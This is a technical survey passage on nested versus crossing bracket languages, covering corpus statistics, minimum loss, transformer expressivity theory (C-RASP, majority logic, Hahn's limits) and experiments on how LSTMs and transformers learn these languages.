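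How a program resolves collisions matters because nested distances are always odd. The brackets between two nested partners all pair with each other, so there is an even number of them. A crossing corpus that followed the nested distribution exactly would therefore also have only odd distances. It could contain `( [ { ) ] }`, where all three distances are 3, but not `( [ ) ]`, the simplest crossing string, where both are 2. In the collision above, moving the second partner from position 6 to position 7 gives it a distance of 4, which nesting never produces. Moving it to position 8 keeps the distance odd but increases it from 3 to 5, which makes the link too long to match the nested distribution.

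In corpora that match only depth, crossing strings include even dependency distances, but nested strings never do. A network trained on the nested corpus could therefore ignore every second position when it looks for a bracket's partner, a shortcut that does not help with crossing brackets or English.

Matching distances equalises only the mean depth, which must be half the mean distance. Depth can still vary differently from place to place. In a nested string it drifts, with long shallow stretches and occasional deep ones. If a program draws each distance separately, the number of open brackets should stay nearer to its average, because a large number of open brackets means that many closing positions lie ahead. Depth and distance both depend on the same links, so a generator that copies one distribution exactly will usually change the other.

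### Crossing makes the closing bracket harder to predict

Neither kind of matching removes the extra uncertainty about which bracket closes next in a crossing string. Budnikov and Yamshchikov's results show how much this uncertainty adds to the loss. They trained networks of 8 million weights on each language until the loss was close to its theoretical minimum or had long stopped falling. The losses were 3.3 nats per token for nested strings and 3.8 for crossing ones (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), which correspond to perplexities of about 27 and 45.

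Those figures can be nearly reproduced without a network. The minimum loss is the average uncertainty that the generator itself creates, and with p = 0.4 and 250 equally likely types it has three parts:

| source of uncertainty | nested | crossing |
|---|---|---|
| which type opens: half the tokens, log 250 each | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| whether to open or close: five positions in six | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| which open bracket closes | 0 | 0.41 |
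| **total, in nats per token** | **3.32** | **3.74** |

The coin matters at only five in six positions, because at the rest the stack is empty, so the next bracket must open. The last part comes from averaging log m over the closing brackets, where m is the number of brackets open at that moment.

Both networks came within about 0.1 nats of these totals, so most of the gap between 3.3 and 3.8 comes from the corpus itself, and more training could not remove it.

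The same calculation for Hu and colleagues' generator gives about 2.7 nats for nested strings and 3.7 for crossing ones. The gap is wider than at Budnikov and Yamshchikov's setting because the strings are deeper, with an average of 8 open brackets compared with 2.5, so a closing bracket has more candidates.

The unequal minimum loss also affects comparisons of the two languages' difficulty. Budnikov and Yamshchikov took a network trained on one language and adjusted only its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens, to fit the other. The loss was 4.4 going from nested to crossing strings and 3.5 going from crossing to nested, and they conclude that the crossing language is more complex. More than half of this 0.9 difference comes from the unequal minimums. Compared with networks trained in full on each language, the adjusted networks' loss is 0.6 higher on crossing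 strings and 0.2 higher on nested strings, which still supports their conclusion, but by a smaller margin.

Their third corpus shows that raw loss can be a poor measure of a language's complexity. It uses the crossing rule but limits each run of 16 tokens to eight bracket types, so every run is a shuffled set of the same 16 symbols. A network can work out the last symbol of a run from the other 15, and theirs did so with almost no error. The added rule lowered the loss to 2.0, even though it makes the language more complex than plain crossing brackets by their measure.

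Unequal predictability could also explain any benefit of crossing. When a bracket closes in a nested string, only one earlier token determines its type. In a crossing string, any open bracket might close next, so a network has to attend to all of them to achieve low loss. Learning to do this may help the network process text, whether or not any links cross.

A generator that always closed the oldest open bracket would produce crossing links without any uncertainty about which bracket closes. If it chose between opening and closing with the same probabilities as the nested generator, the two corpora would have the same minimum loss. But its dependency distances would have the narrowest spread, so they would no longer match those of the nested corpus.

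### Counting open brackets or timing them

The two ways of choosing a closing bracket also give a network different tasks. If the program picks evenly among the open types, as Hu and colleagues' does, the best prediction depends only on which types are open and how many brackets are open in total, not on when each one opened. The network therefore only needs to keep one count of open brackets per type.

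In a corpus with distances fixed in advance, each bracket has its own clock. The chance that it closes now depends on how long it has been open, so the counts no longer suffice. After `( [ {`, with every position so far holding an opening bracket, the chance that each closing bracket comes next is as follows:

| next symbol | nested, p = 0.49 | crossing, even choice, p = 0.5 | crossing, distance drawn in advance |
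|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| `]` | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| `)` | 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The last column does not account for collisions. The curly bracket has just opened, so its chance of closing now is the probability of a distance of 1, which is 0.51. The round bracket would close at a distance of 3, which has probability 0.127. Since it did not close at distance 1, which happens 49% of the time, its chance of closing now is 0.127/0.49, or 0.26. The square bracket would need a distance of 2, which the nested distribution rules out.

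In this column, the most recently opened bracket is the most likely to close, as it is under nesting. A bracket that has been open for a long time becomes less and less likely to close at any given step. A distance-matched crossing corpus therefore still has a strong statistical bias toward last-in, first-out order, even though its rule allows any order. Choosing evenly among the open brackets removes this bias, so remembering the order in which they opened doesn't help a network trained on that corpus predict which will close next.

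Counters are enough to check a crossing string, but a network trained on distance-matched crossing strings also needs the position of every open bracket to predict the next symbol as well as possible. That is more information than a stack holds. In 2020 Papadimitriou and Jurafsky described the task similarly, saying that a model has to look back and work out which earlier tokens are due for a match.

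Repeated types complicate that task, since a string such as `( [ ( ] )` does not show which round bracket has closed. This ambiguity is harmless if every open bracket is equally likely to close next, because the count of open round brackets is the same either way. But it matters if the chance of closing depends on how long a bracket has been open, because the remaining round bracket may have opened two positions ago or four. With ten brackets open, the chance that some type is open more than once is about 17% for 250 equally common types and about one half for the uneven frequencies of the 2023 corpora. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a more recent corpus, MP-Struct Core, that removes the ambiguity by placing marker tokens beside each pair.

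Hu and colleagues treat the 2023 corpora as instances of their own two languages and count the earlier result in favour of their hypothesis. The 2023 corpora do follow the closing rules of those languages, but the same prefix calls for different predictions in the two crossing corpora, and only the 2023 crossing corpus has dependency distances matched to those of its nested counterpart. If both crossing corpora give better results than their nested counterparts, that is evidence that the advantage does not depend on one way of drawing distances. It cannot show that crossing causes the advantage, because the closing bracket was also less predictable in both crossing corpora.

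## Which of the two can a transformer represent?

A transformer can represent both languages at any string length if it stores its numbers with more digits as the strings get longer. The crossing language is simpler to check, even though no context-free grammar generates it, because the transformer can do so by averaging over everything it has read so far. To check nested brackets of several types, it must also find one particular earlier bracket and compare its type with the closing bracket's.

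### Counting by averaging

The left-to-right test for crossing brackets needs one running count per type, and a transformer has no counter to raise and lower as it reads. It can get the same information from an average. The weights in an attention head come from matching a "query", computed from the current token, with a "key" from each token so far. If every key is zero, all the matches are equal and every token gets the same weight. The head's output is then the plain average of the "values" that the tokens carry. If ( carries +1, ) carries −1 and all other symbols carry 0, the output after i symbols is

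(round openers − round closers) / i

Dividing by i doesn't change the sign of the count or whether it is zero, and the test needs no other information.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* builds a full recogniser this way. Each bracket type has two numbers, +1 and −1 for the opening bracket and −1 and +1 for the closing one. The first layer averages them. A feed-forward step, which works on each position separately, then replaces negative numbers with zero, so a type's second number is above zero only where its closing brackets outnumber its opening ones. Another layer checks that no type's second number is ever above zero and that all the averages are zero at the end.

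| position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first string** | ( | [ | ) | ] |
| round average | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| square average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **second string** | ( | ] | [ | ) |
| round average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| square average | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The network accepts `( [ ) ]`. It rejects `( ] [ )`, even though the numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type match, because the average for square brackets is negative at position 2. Small networks trained on crossing brackets learned to compute the same ratio of depth to length.

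The averages shrink as the string grows. One open bracket among a million symbols gives an average of one millionth, which the network has to distinguish from zero. This takes about 20 binary digits, plus one more each time the length doubles. Theorists call this logarithmic precision, and most of the positive results below assume it.

### Why nesting needs more than counts

The strings `( [ ( )` and `[ ( ( )` contain the same symbols in the same numbers and end with the same two symbols. Under the nested rule, the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first and `)` in the second. An equal-weight average over the symbols is identical for both strings, so it can't determine which bracket is required. The crossing rule allows either closing bracket after either string, so the average is enough in that case.

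The missing order can be recovered from depth, counted over all bracket types together. An opening bracket's level is the depth just after it, and a closing bracket's level is the depth just before it. Opening and closing brackets alternate at each level, because the depth cannot rise to a level a second time without first falling below it. So the first opening bracket at a level matches the first closing bracket at that level, the second matches the second, and so on.

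| symbol | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| number at that level | 1st | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

A string is nested if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, and if every closing bracket has the same type as the opener with the same level and number. In `( [ ) ]` the levels are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so `[` pairs with `)`, and the string fails because their types differ.

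Hu and colleagues use this construction, but their printed formula numbers opening and closing brackets in a single sequence and requires an earlier partner for every symbol. It therefore rejects even `( [ ] )`. Numbering opening and closing brackets separately, and requiring partners only for closing brackets, fixes the formula.

### A lower and an upper bound on transformers

Two formal systems make the difference between counting and pairing precise. One is C-RASP, a small programming language. Yang and Chiang (2024) designed it in *Counting Like Transformers* so that every C-RASP program can be converted into a transformer. Each line of a program computes a truth value or a whole number at every position of the input. A line can test which symbol is there, combine earlier truth values, compare two counts, or count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true. The program's answer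 is the truth value of its last line at the last position.

Each count becomes an attention head with equal weights, which returns a proportion instead of a count. Comparisons remain correct because both sides are divided by the same i. C-RASP is therefore a lower bound on what transformers can recognise, meaning that if a language has a C-RASP program, some transformer recognises it.

The crossing language has a program. In Hu and colleagues' notation, where # counts the positions so far at which something holds, it requires for every bracket type t that

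#[ (ₜ ] = #[ )ₜ ]  and  #[ #[ )ₜ ] > #[ (ₜ ] ] = 0

The first condition makes the totals equal. The second counts the positions where closers outnumber openers and requires that there be none.

First-order logic with majority gives an upper bound on what transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise. Its sentences describe positions in a string using "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions", and the last of these is enough to define exact counts. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that every such transformer can be translated into a sentence of this logic, so none can recognise a language that the logic cannot define.

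The logic can define the nested language because it can express the pairing by level and number. That alone doesn't prove that a transformer can recognise nested brackets, since the translation runs only from transformers to logic. C-RASP cannot state the pairing directly, because "the bracket at j is the partner of the bracket at i" relates two positions and each line of a C-RASP program describes only one.

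*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) describes C-RASP as a highly restricted fragment of majority logic. C-RASP cannot define the set of strings with an even number of 1s, which a two-state machine can recognise.

### Why no C-RASP program recognises nesting

A different program might avoid the pairing, so the impossibility needs a proof. Hu and colleagues prove it by having Alice send Bob a message about the first half of a string. No count in C-RASP includes later positions, so Alice can run the program on her half and send Bob the totals, and Bob can continue from there. If her half has n symbols, each total lies between 0 and n and takes about log₂(n + 1) bits. A program has a fixed number of counts, so the length of the whole message grows only with log n.

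For nested brackets, suppose Alice's half consists of n opening brackets of two types. There are 2ⁿ such rows, and each has exactly one row of n closing brackets that completes it. If two rows produced the same message, Bob would give the same answer for both, even when his half completes only one of them. Alice therefore needs 2ⁿ different messages, which takes n bits.

Suppose a program has 20 counts and Alice holds 200 brackets. Each total has 201 possible values, so there are 201²⁰ possible messages, or about 2¹⁵³, but she would need 2²⁰⁰. The program must therefore give a wrong answer on some string of 400 symbols. A program with more counts fails in the same way on a longer string.

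The copy language has no program for the same reason, while crossing brackets need only Alice's counts.

The proof applies to C-RASP programs and to transformers that, like them, use only equal-weight averages. Ordinary attention can also give nearly all its weight to one token, chosen by its content. For several years, researchers did not know whether that was enough to represent nesting.

### Hahn's two limits

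The first answers were negative. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied two idealisations of attention. In "hard" attention, each head reads only the best-matching token. In "soft" attention, which real models use, each head spreads its weight over all tokens.

For hard attention, Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the symbols in a suitable way can capture the attention of every head. The network's answer then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string. If the first fifth of a string is opening brackets and the last fifth is closing ones, the middle can still balance or fail to balance, and that depends on far more symbols than the network's answer does. The proof works with a single bracket type, so it rules out both the nested and the crossing language, and it holds for any precision and any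 positional information.

The limit for soft attention is weaker. Replacing one symbol, other than the last, changes the network's final activations by at most a constant divided by the input length n. For example, `( [ ] [ ]` and `[ [ ] [ ]` differ only in their first symbol, but that symbol determines whether the next closing bracket must be `)` or `]`. If thousands of symbols follow the first one, the activations for the two strings become almost equal, and so do the network's predictions. The average loss on nested text then stays above the minimum by a fixed amount.

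This argument limits how confident a network can be. A network could still give the correct bracket a slightly higher probability every time, and Hahn explains that proving a similar limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Only one bracket is open at the end of each example, so the correct closing bracket is the same under the nesting and crossing rules. The argument therefore also applies to crossing text if the depth often returns to one.

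The soft-attention result assumes that no step of the network can enlarge a small difference by more than a fixed factor. Layer normalisation, a standard part of real transformers, violates this assumption because it rescales a token's numbers to a standard size, so it can magnify numbers as small as 1/n by a factor of n.

### Finding the partner by its depth

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions for nested brackets with at most D open at once. The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and adjacent partners cancel out. In `( [ ] )`, the square pair cancels in the first layer and the round pair in the second. A final layer checks that no brackets remain. Hahn's proof doesn't apply because it starts with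 a long run of opening brackets, which the depth limit forbids.

The second construction uses soft attention and needs only two layers, whatever the depth limit D. The first layer computes the depth d by averaging, which gives d/i at position i. To look up a bracket by its depth, the network has to remove the i, so it forms the pair (d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i) and normalises it to length 1. With a limit of 3 and a depth of 2, the pair is (0.5, 0.75) at position 4 and (0.005, 0.0075) at position 400. Both become (0.55, 0.83) after normalisation, so equal depths look the same wherever they occur.

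The second layer scores each earlier token by how well its depth matches the current depth, whether it is an opening bracket, and how recent it is, in decreasing order of influence. The highest-scoring token is the latest opening bracket that brought the string to its current depth, which is the top of the stack. After `( [ ]` the depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket that reached depth 1 is the round one, so `)` may come next. The attention patterns in trained two-layer networks fit this design. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* that each symbol in the second layer attended almost entirely to itself or to one earlier symbol.

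An appendix to the 2021 paper removes the depth limit by replacing D with the string length n. The representations of neighbouring depths are then much closer together, but logarithmic precision is still enough to distinguish them. The network must also receive n as an input, and Yao and colleagues warn that training may not find this solution in practice.

The networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* need neither the length nor any encoding of positions, only a special token at the start of each string. In an equal-weight average, that token's share falls as the string grows, so the share indicates the position. Five layers can then recognise nested brackets of unlimited depth. The first three compute position and depth, the fourth matches each closing bracket with the nearest opener at the right depth, and the fifth checks that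 every match was correct and that the final depth is zero.

Without a start token or position encoding, a transformer's attention computes the same average for (, (( and ((((, so the network cannot tell them apart. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* shows that such a network can handle one bracket type at unlimited depth but cannot enforce a maximum depth of two, even though a depth limit makes the language simpler for a finite-state machine.

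| result | attention | assumptions | language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn: impossible | hard | fixed number of layers | nested and crossing, any depth |
| Hahn: loss stays above the minimum | soft | no step magnifies small differences without limit | nested with two types, any depth |
| Yao and colleagues: possible | hard, D + 1 layers | position i/n, logarithmic precision | nested, depth at most D |
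| Yao and colleagues: possible | soft, 2 layers | the same, with layer normalisation | nested, depth at most D |
| Yao and colleagues: possible | soft, 2 layers | the same, with n as an input | nested, any depth |
| *Theoretical Analysis*: possible | soft, 5 layers for nesting | start token, layer normalisation, no position encoding | nested and crossing, any depth |

Whether a transformer can represent either language depends on its numerical precision. Yao and colleagues prove that a hard-attention network needs logarithmic precision even for a depth of two, because with less it could not give every position its own label. For soft attention, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a proof that transformers with a fixed number of digits can compute only what a class of circuits that cannot count without limit can compute. Such transformers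 therefore cannot represent either bracket language at every length.

To produce nested text with k types of bracket, the 2024 construction uses lists of numbers whose length grows as log k. For crossing text, where several closing brackets may be legal at once, the length grows faster, in proportion to k. Constructions with shorter lists may exist.

### Other context-free languages

Nested brackets are an easy case among context-free languages. A general grammar may allow many ways to divide a string, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers has little capacity to try them. Researchers have therefore studied two extensions, both defined in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). Looping runs the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Padding adds blank tokens after the input as working space.

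*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proved that transformers with both extensions can recognise every context-free language. For a string of N symbols, the construction needs loops in proportion to log N and blank tokens in proportion to N⁶. The loops are needed to cut the tree of grammar rules repeatedly into pieces at most half its size, which takes about log N rounds. A cut can leave a piece with a gap in it, and describing such a piece takes four positions, two for its ends and two for the gap. There are therefore about N⁴ possible pieces, each with about N² places for the next cut, which is why the number of blank tokens grows as N⁶.

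For a string of 100 symbols, N⁶ blank tokens is a trillion. If the grammar gives each string only one structure, N³ blank tokens are enough, which is a million for a string of that length, but the number of loops rises to the square of log N.

Nested brackets need none of this, as the constructions with two and five layers show. Logical formulas that evaluate to true, such as "(true or false) and true", also form a context-free language, but recognising them requires more layers as they get longer, unless a standard conjecture about circuits is false. A transformer that can match brackets may therefore lack the depth to evaluate the formulas inside them.

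All the limits on brackets above apply to a single pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps before answering removes these limits in principle. Altabaa and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can then simulate any computation, given enough steps.

### The Chomsky hierarchy does not order difficulty

Hu and colleagues cross the two classifications:

| | context-free | not context-free |
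|---|---|---|
| **has a C-RASP program** | nested, one type | crossing |
| **only in majority logic** | nested, two or more types | copy language |

Each row contains a language from each column, so a language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't determine whether a transformer can handle it by counting. Regular languages are the simplest class in the hierarchy, but Jerad and colleagues note that some of them are beyond every transformer with a fixed number of layers if the conjecture about circuits holds. The crossing language isn't even multiple context-free, yet a transformer can recognize it using a few averages.

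The claim that nesting is harder depends heavily on C-RASP. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, six of which make predictions about brackets. For unlimited depth, three of the six rule out nesting even with one type, so they must also rule out crossing. Two others allow nesting with any number of types, and they also allow everything in C-RASP, including crossing. The sixth, C-RASP, is the only one that separates the two languages.

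C-RASP also leaves out attention that selects a token by its content, which the depth lookup uses. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this omission can greatly lengthen a program. For one family of lookup tasks of size m, a single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a length that grows roughly as 2ᵐ. The theory therefore shows that nesting requires a kind of operation that crossing does not, but it does not show that this operation is hard for a transformer to learn.

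Hu and colleagues prefer C-RASP because it may also indicate which languages a network learns in a way that generalises to longer strings. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer consistent with all strings up to some length. They showed that some length is enough, but that length may be very long. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for the class of programs that put one count inside another, as the crossing program does. The crossing program itself may still be learnable from short strings.

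Limiting the depth removes the separation. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum depth, a C-RASP program can recognize nested brackets with any number of types. Every corpus has such a maximum. At Hu and colleagues' depth limit, a stack needs 96 bits, which about ten counts could hold in sequences as long as theirs. The communication argument therefore does not rule out a short counting program for the nested strings on which their networks trained.

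## What do trained networks learn when given these languages?

A proof that some transformer recognises a language does not show that training will produce one. Most experiments on this question use a variant of next-token prediction in which the network reads a correct string from left to right and, after each symbol, marks every symbol that could legally come next. Opening brackets are always legal, so the difficulty is in deciding which closing brackets are. A perfect network can reach zero error on either language, which makes results easier to compare than in ordinary next-token prediction, where the two languages have different minimum losses.

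Experimenters usually count a string as correct only if the network is right at every step. By this standard, a network that is right at 99% of steps, with its errors scattered at random, would get just 37% of 100-symbol strings right.

### Recurrent networks learn to count

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small recurrent networks on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. They tested them on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. For both languages they drew the strings from a nested grammar, and with two bracket types they changed only the answers that the network had to give. Distances and depths therefore followed the same distribution in both corpora, which neither way of matching separate nested and crossing corpora achieves. These are the median percentages of correct strings over ten LSTMs:

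| answers follow | training strings | new strings, 2–50 symbols | new strings, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing rule, two types | 100 | 100 | 99.35 |
| crossing rule, six types | 100 | 100 | 98.14 |
| nested rule, two types | 35.82 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

The LSTMs had four units for two bracket types and eight units for six types. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the memory cells of a six-type network, and six of its eight units each rose and fell with the number of open brackets of one type. A network with only two units was enough for two types.

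Using the same strings also limits the result, because every string was nested, so none contained crossing brackets such as `( [ ) ]`. The LSTMs learned to keep a count for each bracket type on nested input, but the experiment does not show how well they would do on crossing input.

The failure on nesting is probably partly due to the network's small size, because four units leave little room for a stack that can be 25 brackets deep. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang trained an LSTM with 320 units on 32,000 strings instead of 10,000. On nested strings with two bracket types, it got 88.3% right at lengths of 76 to 100 symbols and 73.2% at 102 to 126.

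### Transformers on longer strings

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal repeated the crossing experiment with transformers, using nested strings with crossing answers as before. They varied how the network gets information about token order. Absolute position encodings give each position its own list of numbers, and relative encodings describe how far apart two tokens are. A network with neither can infer order only from masking, which stops a token from attending to later ones.

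Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the nested rule, with and without a special token at the start of each string. Both groups trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. The table gives the percentage of longer strings that each network got right, with two bracket types:

| rule | network | 52–100 symbols | 102–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing | transformer, absolute encodings | 85.2 | 63.3 |
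| crossing | transformer, relative encodings | 51.6 | 3.8 |
| crossing | transformer, masking only | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| crossing | LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | | **76–100 symbols** | **102–126 symbols** |
| nested | transformer, no start token | 14.5 | near 0 |
| nested | transformer, start token | 93.3 | 58.8 |
| nested | LSTM, no start token | 88.3 | 73.2 |

All four networks trained on crossing brackets scored 100.0% at the training lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that position encodings hurt performance on longer strings because those strings use encodings that were absent from training. The drop is larger with more bracket types. With six types, the transformer with absolute position encodings scored 16.6% on the longest strings, while the one with masking alone scored 94.0%.

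For nesting, the start token matters most. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that it gives a closing bracket something to attend to when no other bracket is open, like a marker for an empty stack. Without it, accuracy on strings with two bracket types fell from about 38% at depth 10 to zero beyond depth 20, compared with a fall from about 94% to about 72% with it.

The crossing networks had at most 17,888 weights and the nested ones about 1.6 million, so size cannot explain why the crossing networks scored higher. The comparison is still rough, because Bhattamishra and colleagues report the average of their five best settings for each language, which reflects the design's best performance rather than a typical run. The strict scoring also makes the nested transformer look worse than it is. If its errors fall at random, a score of 58.8% on strings of about 114 symbols means roughly one mistake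 in 200 steps.

### When two counts are enough for both

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld found almost no difference between nesting and crossing in transformers, but their strings were much simpler. Written as brackets, the nested strings were (ⁿ [ᵐ ]ᵐ )ⁿ and the crossing ones (ⁿ [ᵐ )ⁿ ]ᵐ, the pattern from the pumping proof. The networks trained with n and m up to 50 and again had to mark the legal next symbols. In the longer tests, at least one of the two numbers lay in the range shown:

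| order | network | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nested | transformer with position encodings | 99.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| nested | transformer without | 100.0 | 98.0 | 23.0 |
| nested | LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| crossing | transformer with position encodings | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| crossing | transformer without | 100.0 | 92.3 | 27.0 |
| crossing | LSTM | 100.0 | 99.2 | 81.3 |

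The blocks always come in the same order, so a network needs to track only the two counts n and m, whether the links nest or cross. The nested strings therefore don't require a stack. The nearly equal results fit the view that transformers have trouble when counts are not enough, and that crossing itself makes little difference to them.

In the same study, networks classified whole strings as correct or incorrect. One language repeated a word of up to 11 letters, and another followed the word with its mirror image, which nests. Transformers classified 99.5% of the strings correctly in both. When the word grew to 12 letters, they fell to about 50%, which is chance, while LSTMs stayed near 96%. Transformers also failed to extend the looser crossing language, in which symbols need only match in number and may come in any order. On a measure that balances missed strings against false alarms,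 their score dropped from 100 to 60.5 and then 45.1 as the strings grew, compared with 100 and 98.6 for LSTMs. The transformers failed even though they can represent this language's rule, which only requires comparing a few totals.

Researchers disagree about whether classification is the better test. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided it because a network can learn how the experimenter made the incorrect strings instead of learning the rule.

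*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) argues that experiments should train networks to accept or reject strings, because the theorems are about machines that do this. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also often beat the transformer at this task, on languages from several levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Adding next-token prediction as a second training goal sometimes helped, but no combination of goals was consistently best.

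### Telling the failures apart

A network can score low because no setting of its weights gives the right answers, because training failed to find a setting that does, or because training found a shortcut that works only at the training lengths. Accuracy on strings of those lengths helps distinguish these cases.

A transformer without position information cannot represent the rule that one-type brackets may be nested at most two deep. In tests by Bhattamishra and colleagues, such a transformer scored 7.8% even at the training lengths. Position encodings make a solution possible in principle. With them, the score rose to 74.6% at the training lengths, which is still poor, and was 3.1% on longer strings. Training therefore failed to find a solution that the network could represent. Altabaa and colleagues draw the same conclusion about strings with an even number of 1s. Their transformers could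 not fit even the training data, which points to a problem of optimisation, although several theories attribute the difficulty to what transformers can represent.

Perfect accuracy up to the training length and a collapse beyond it suggest that a network has learned a shortcut. Bernardy, Ek and Maraev (2021) identified one in *Can the Transformer Learn Nested Recursion with Symbol Masking?* Their transformers received a whole nested string with some closing brackets hidden and had to fill them in. Each string had ten pairs, drawn from five types. The test hid one closing bracket and everything after it, and the model had to predict the type of the first hidden bracket, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

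The best network trained on matching brackets at most 9 positions apart and got 84% right when distances ran up to 19. Another, trained on strings three deep, got 67% right on strings nine deep. But accuracy did not vary with distance as it would if a network used a stack. It was high for adjacent matching brackets, fell below 50% at distance 13, and was very high again at distance 19.

At distance 19 the hidden bracket is the last symbol and the only one missing. Its type must be the one with more opening than closing brackets, so counting the brackets of each type gives the answer. Training hid 15% of the closing brackets, or one or two per string on average, so counting would often have worked in training too. Bernardy and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to count, with some memory for nearby symbols. Training on nested strings had in effect taught them to keep the counts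 that the crossing language requires.

Counting can also explain an odd result from 2019. Suzgun and colleagues found that a four-unit LSTM, the size that had failed on nesting with two bracket types, could perfectly predict the final closing bracket of a nested string. They suspected that it used a complicated form of counting. Only one bracket is open at that point, so the network can identify its type without knowing the order of the others.

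### Do counting programs predict success?

Hu and colleagues' preference for C-RASP rests partly on experiments in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used eight tasks, such as copying a string and finding its majority symbol, and 17 regular languages assembled by Bhattamishra and colleagues. For 13 of the languages, they found programs in a version of C-RASP extended with some positional information, and they proved that no such program exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages but failed on the other four. They also generalized on copying only when no symbol repeated, which agrees with the theory.

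In 2020, transformers stayed above 90% accuracy beyond the training lengths on only six of 18 regular languages. In the later experiments, they succeeded on at least seven more without a new architecture. These should include the depth-limited bracket languages, since programs for them exist. Huang and colleagues placed each string at a random offset in a longer window, so that every position encoding got some training. They also searched for settings that did well up to length 100, so only the strings of 101 to 150 symbols test generalisation.

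Support for C-RASP as a guide to nesting and crossing is indirect, because the suite included neither two-type nesting without a depth limit nor two-type crossing. Altabaa and colleagues also found a clear exception in k-hop induction, where the network must follow a chain of lookups through earlier tokens. C-RASP predicts that this task is hard for transformers, but small transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs. Matching nested brackets relies on the same kind of lookup by content, so the lack of a C-RASP program for it is a weak reason to expect transformers to fail.

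Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories and found that predictions of which tasks would be hard were much more accurate than predictions of which would be easy, because training may miss a solution that exists. The best position encoding also differed from task to task, which none of the theories explains.

Theory does not yet give a training length that would rule out shortcuts for nesting. Researchers have a bound on that length for one narrow class of counting programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that depth-limited nested brackets fall outside that class.

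### Why attention that looks like a stack is weak evidence of one

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how closely the attention in their transformers resembled a stack. They called a network compatible with a stack on a string if, for every closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its highest weight to the bracket then on top of the stack. With a start token, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths. Without one, compatibility was almost zero on strings of 40 to 50 symbols with two bracket types, yet accuracy on those strings was close to perfect. So a network can get nested strings right, at least at familiar lengths, without any head that resembles a stack.

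In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a "balance condition" for two-layer transformers. If such a network predicts nested brackets correctly at every length, each opening bracket's contribution to the attention output must cancel its partner's. This is because inserting a matched pair, `( )`, in the middle of a nested string doesn't change the legal next closing bracket, but the combined effect of thousands of such pairs would swamp everything else in the attention output unless each pair cancelled out. They prove that the condition is necessary for networks whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and show that a suitable network that meets it can predict nested brackets correctly.

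The condition restricts what the contributions add up to and leaves a great deal of freedom in where attention goes. Even equal weights on every token can satisfy it. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its level, and the string so far is `( [ ] {`:

| symbol | ( | [ | ] | { |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contribution | + round, level 1 | + square, level 2 | − square, level 2 | + curly, level 2 |

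The square brackets cancel, leaving a sum of one round bracket at level 1 and one curly bracket at level 2. Later steps in the network can read the deepest entry, which is curly, and allow only `}`. The sum holds everything a stack would hold, although no head has singled out the top item. This works for strings of any length but only up to a fixed depth, because each level needs its own place in the sum.

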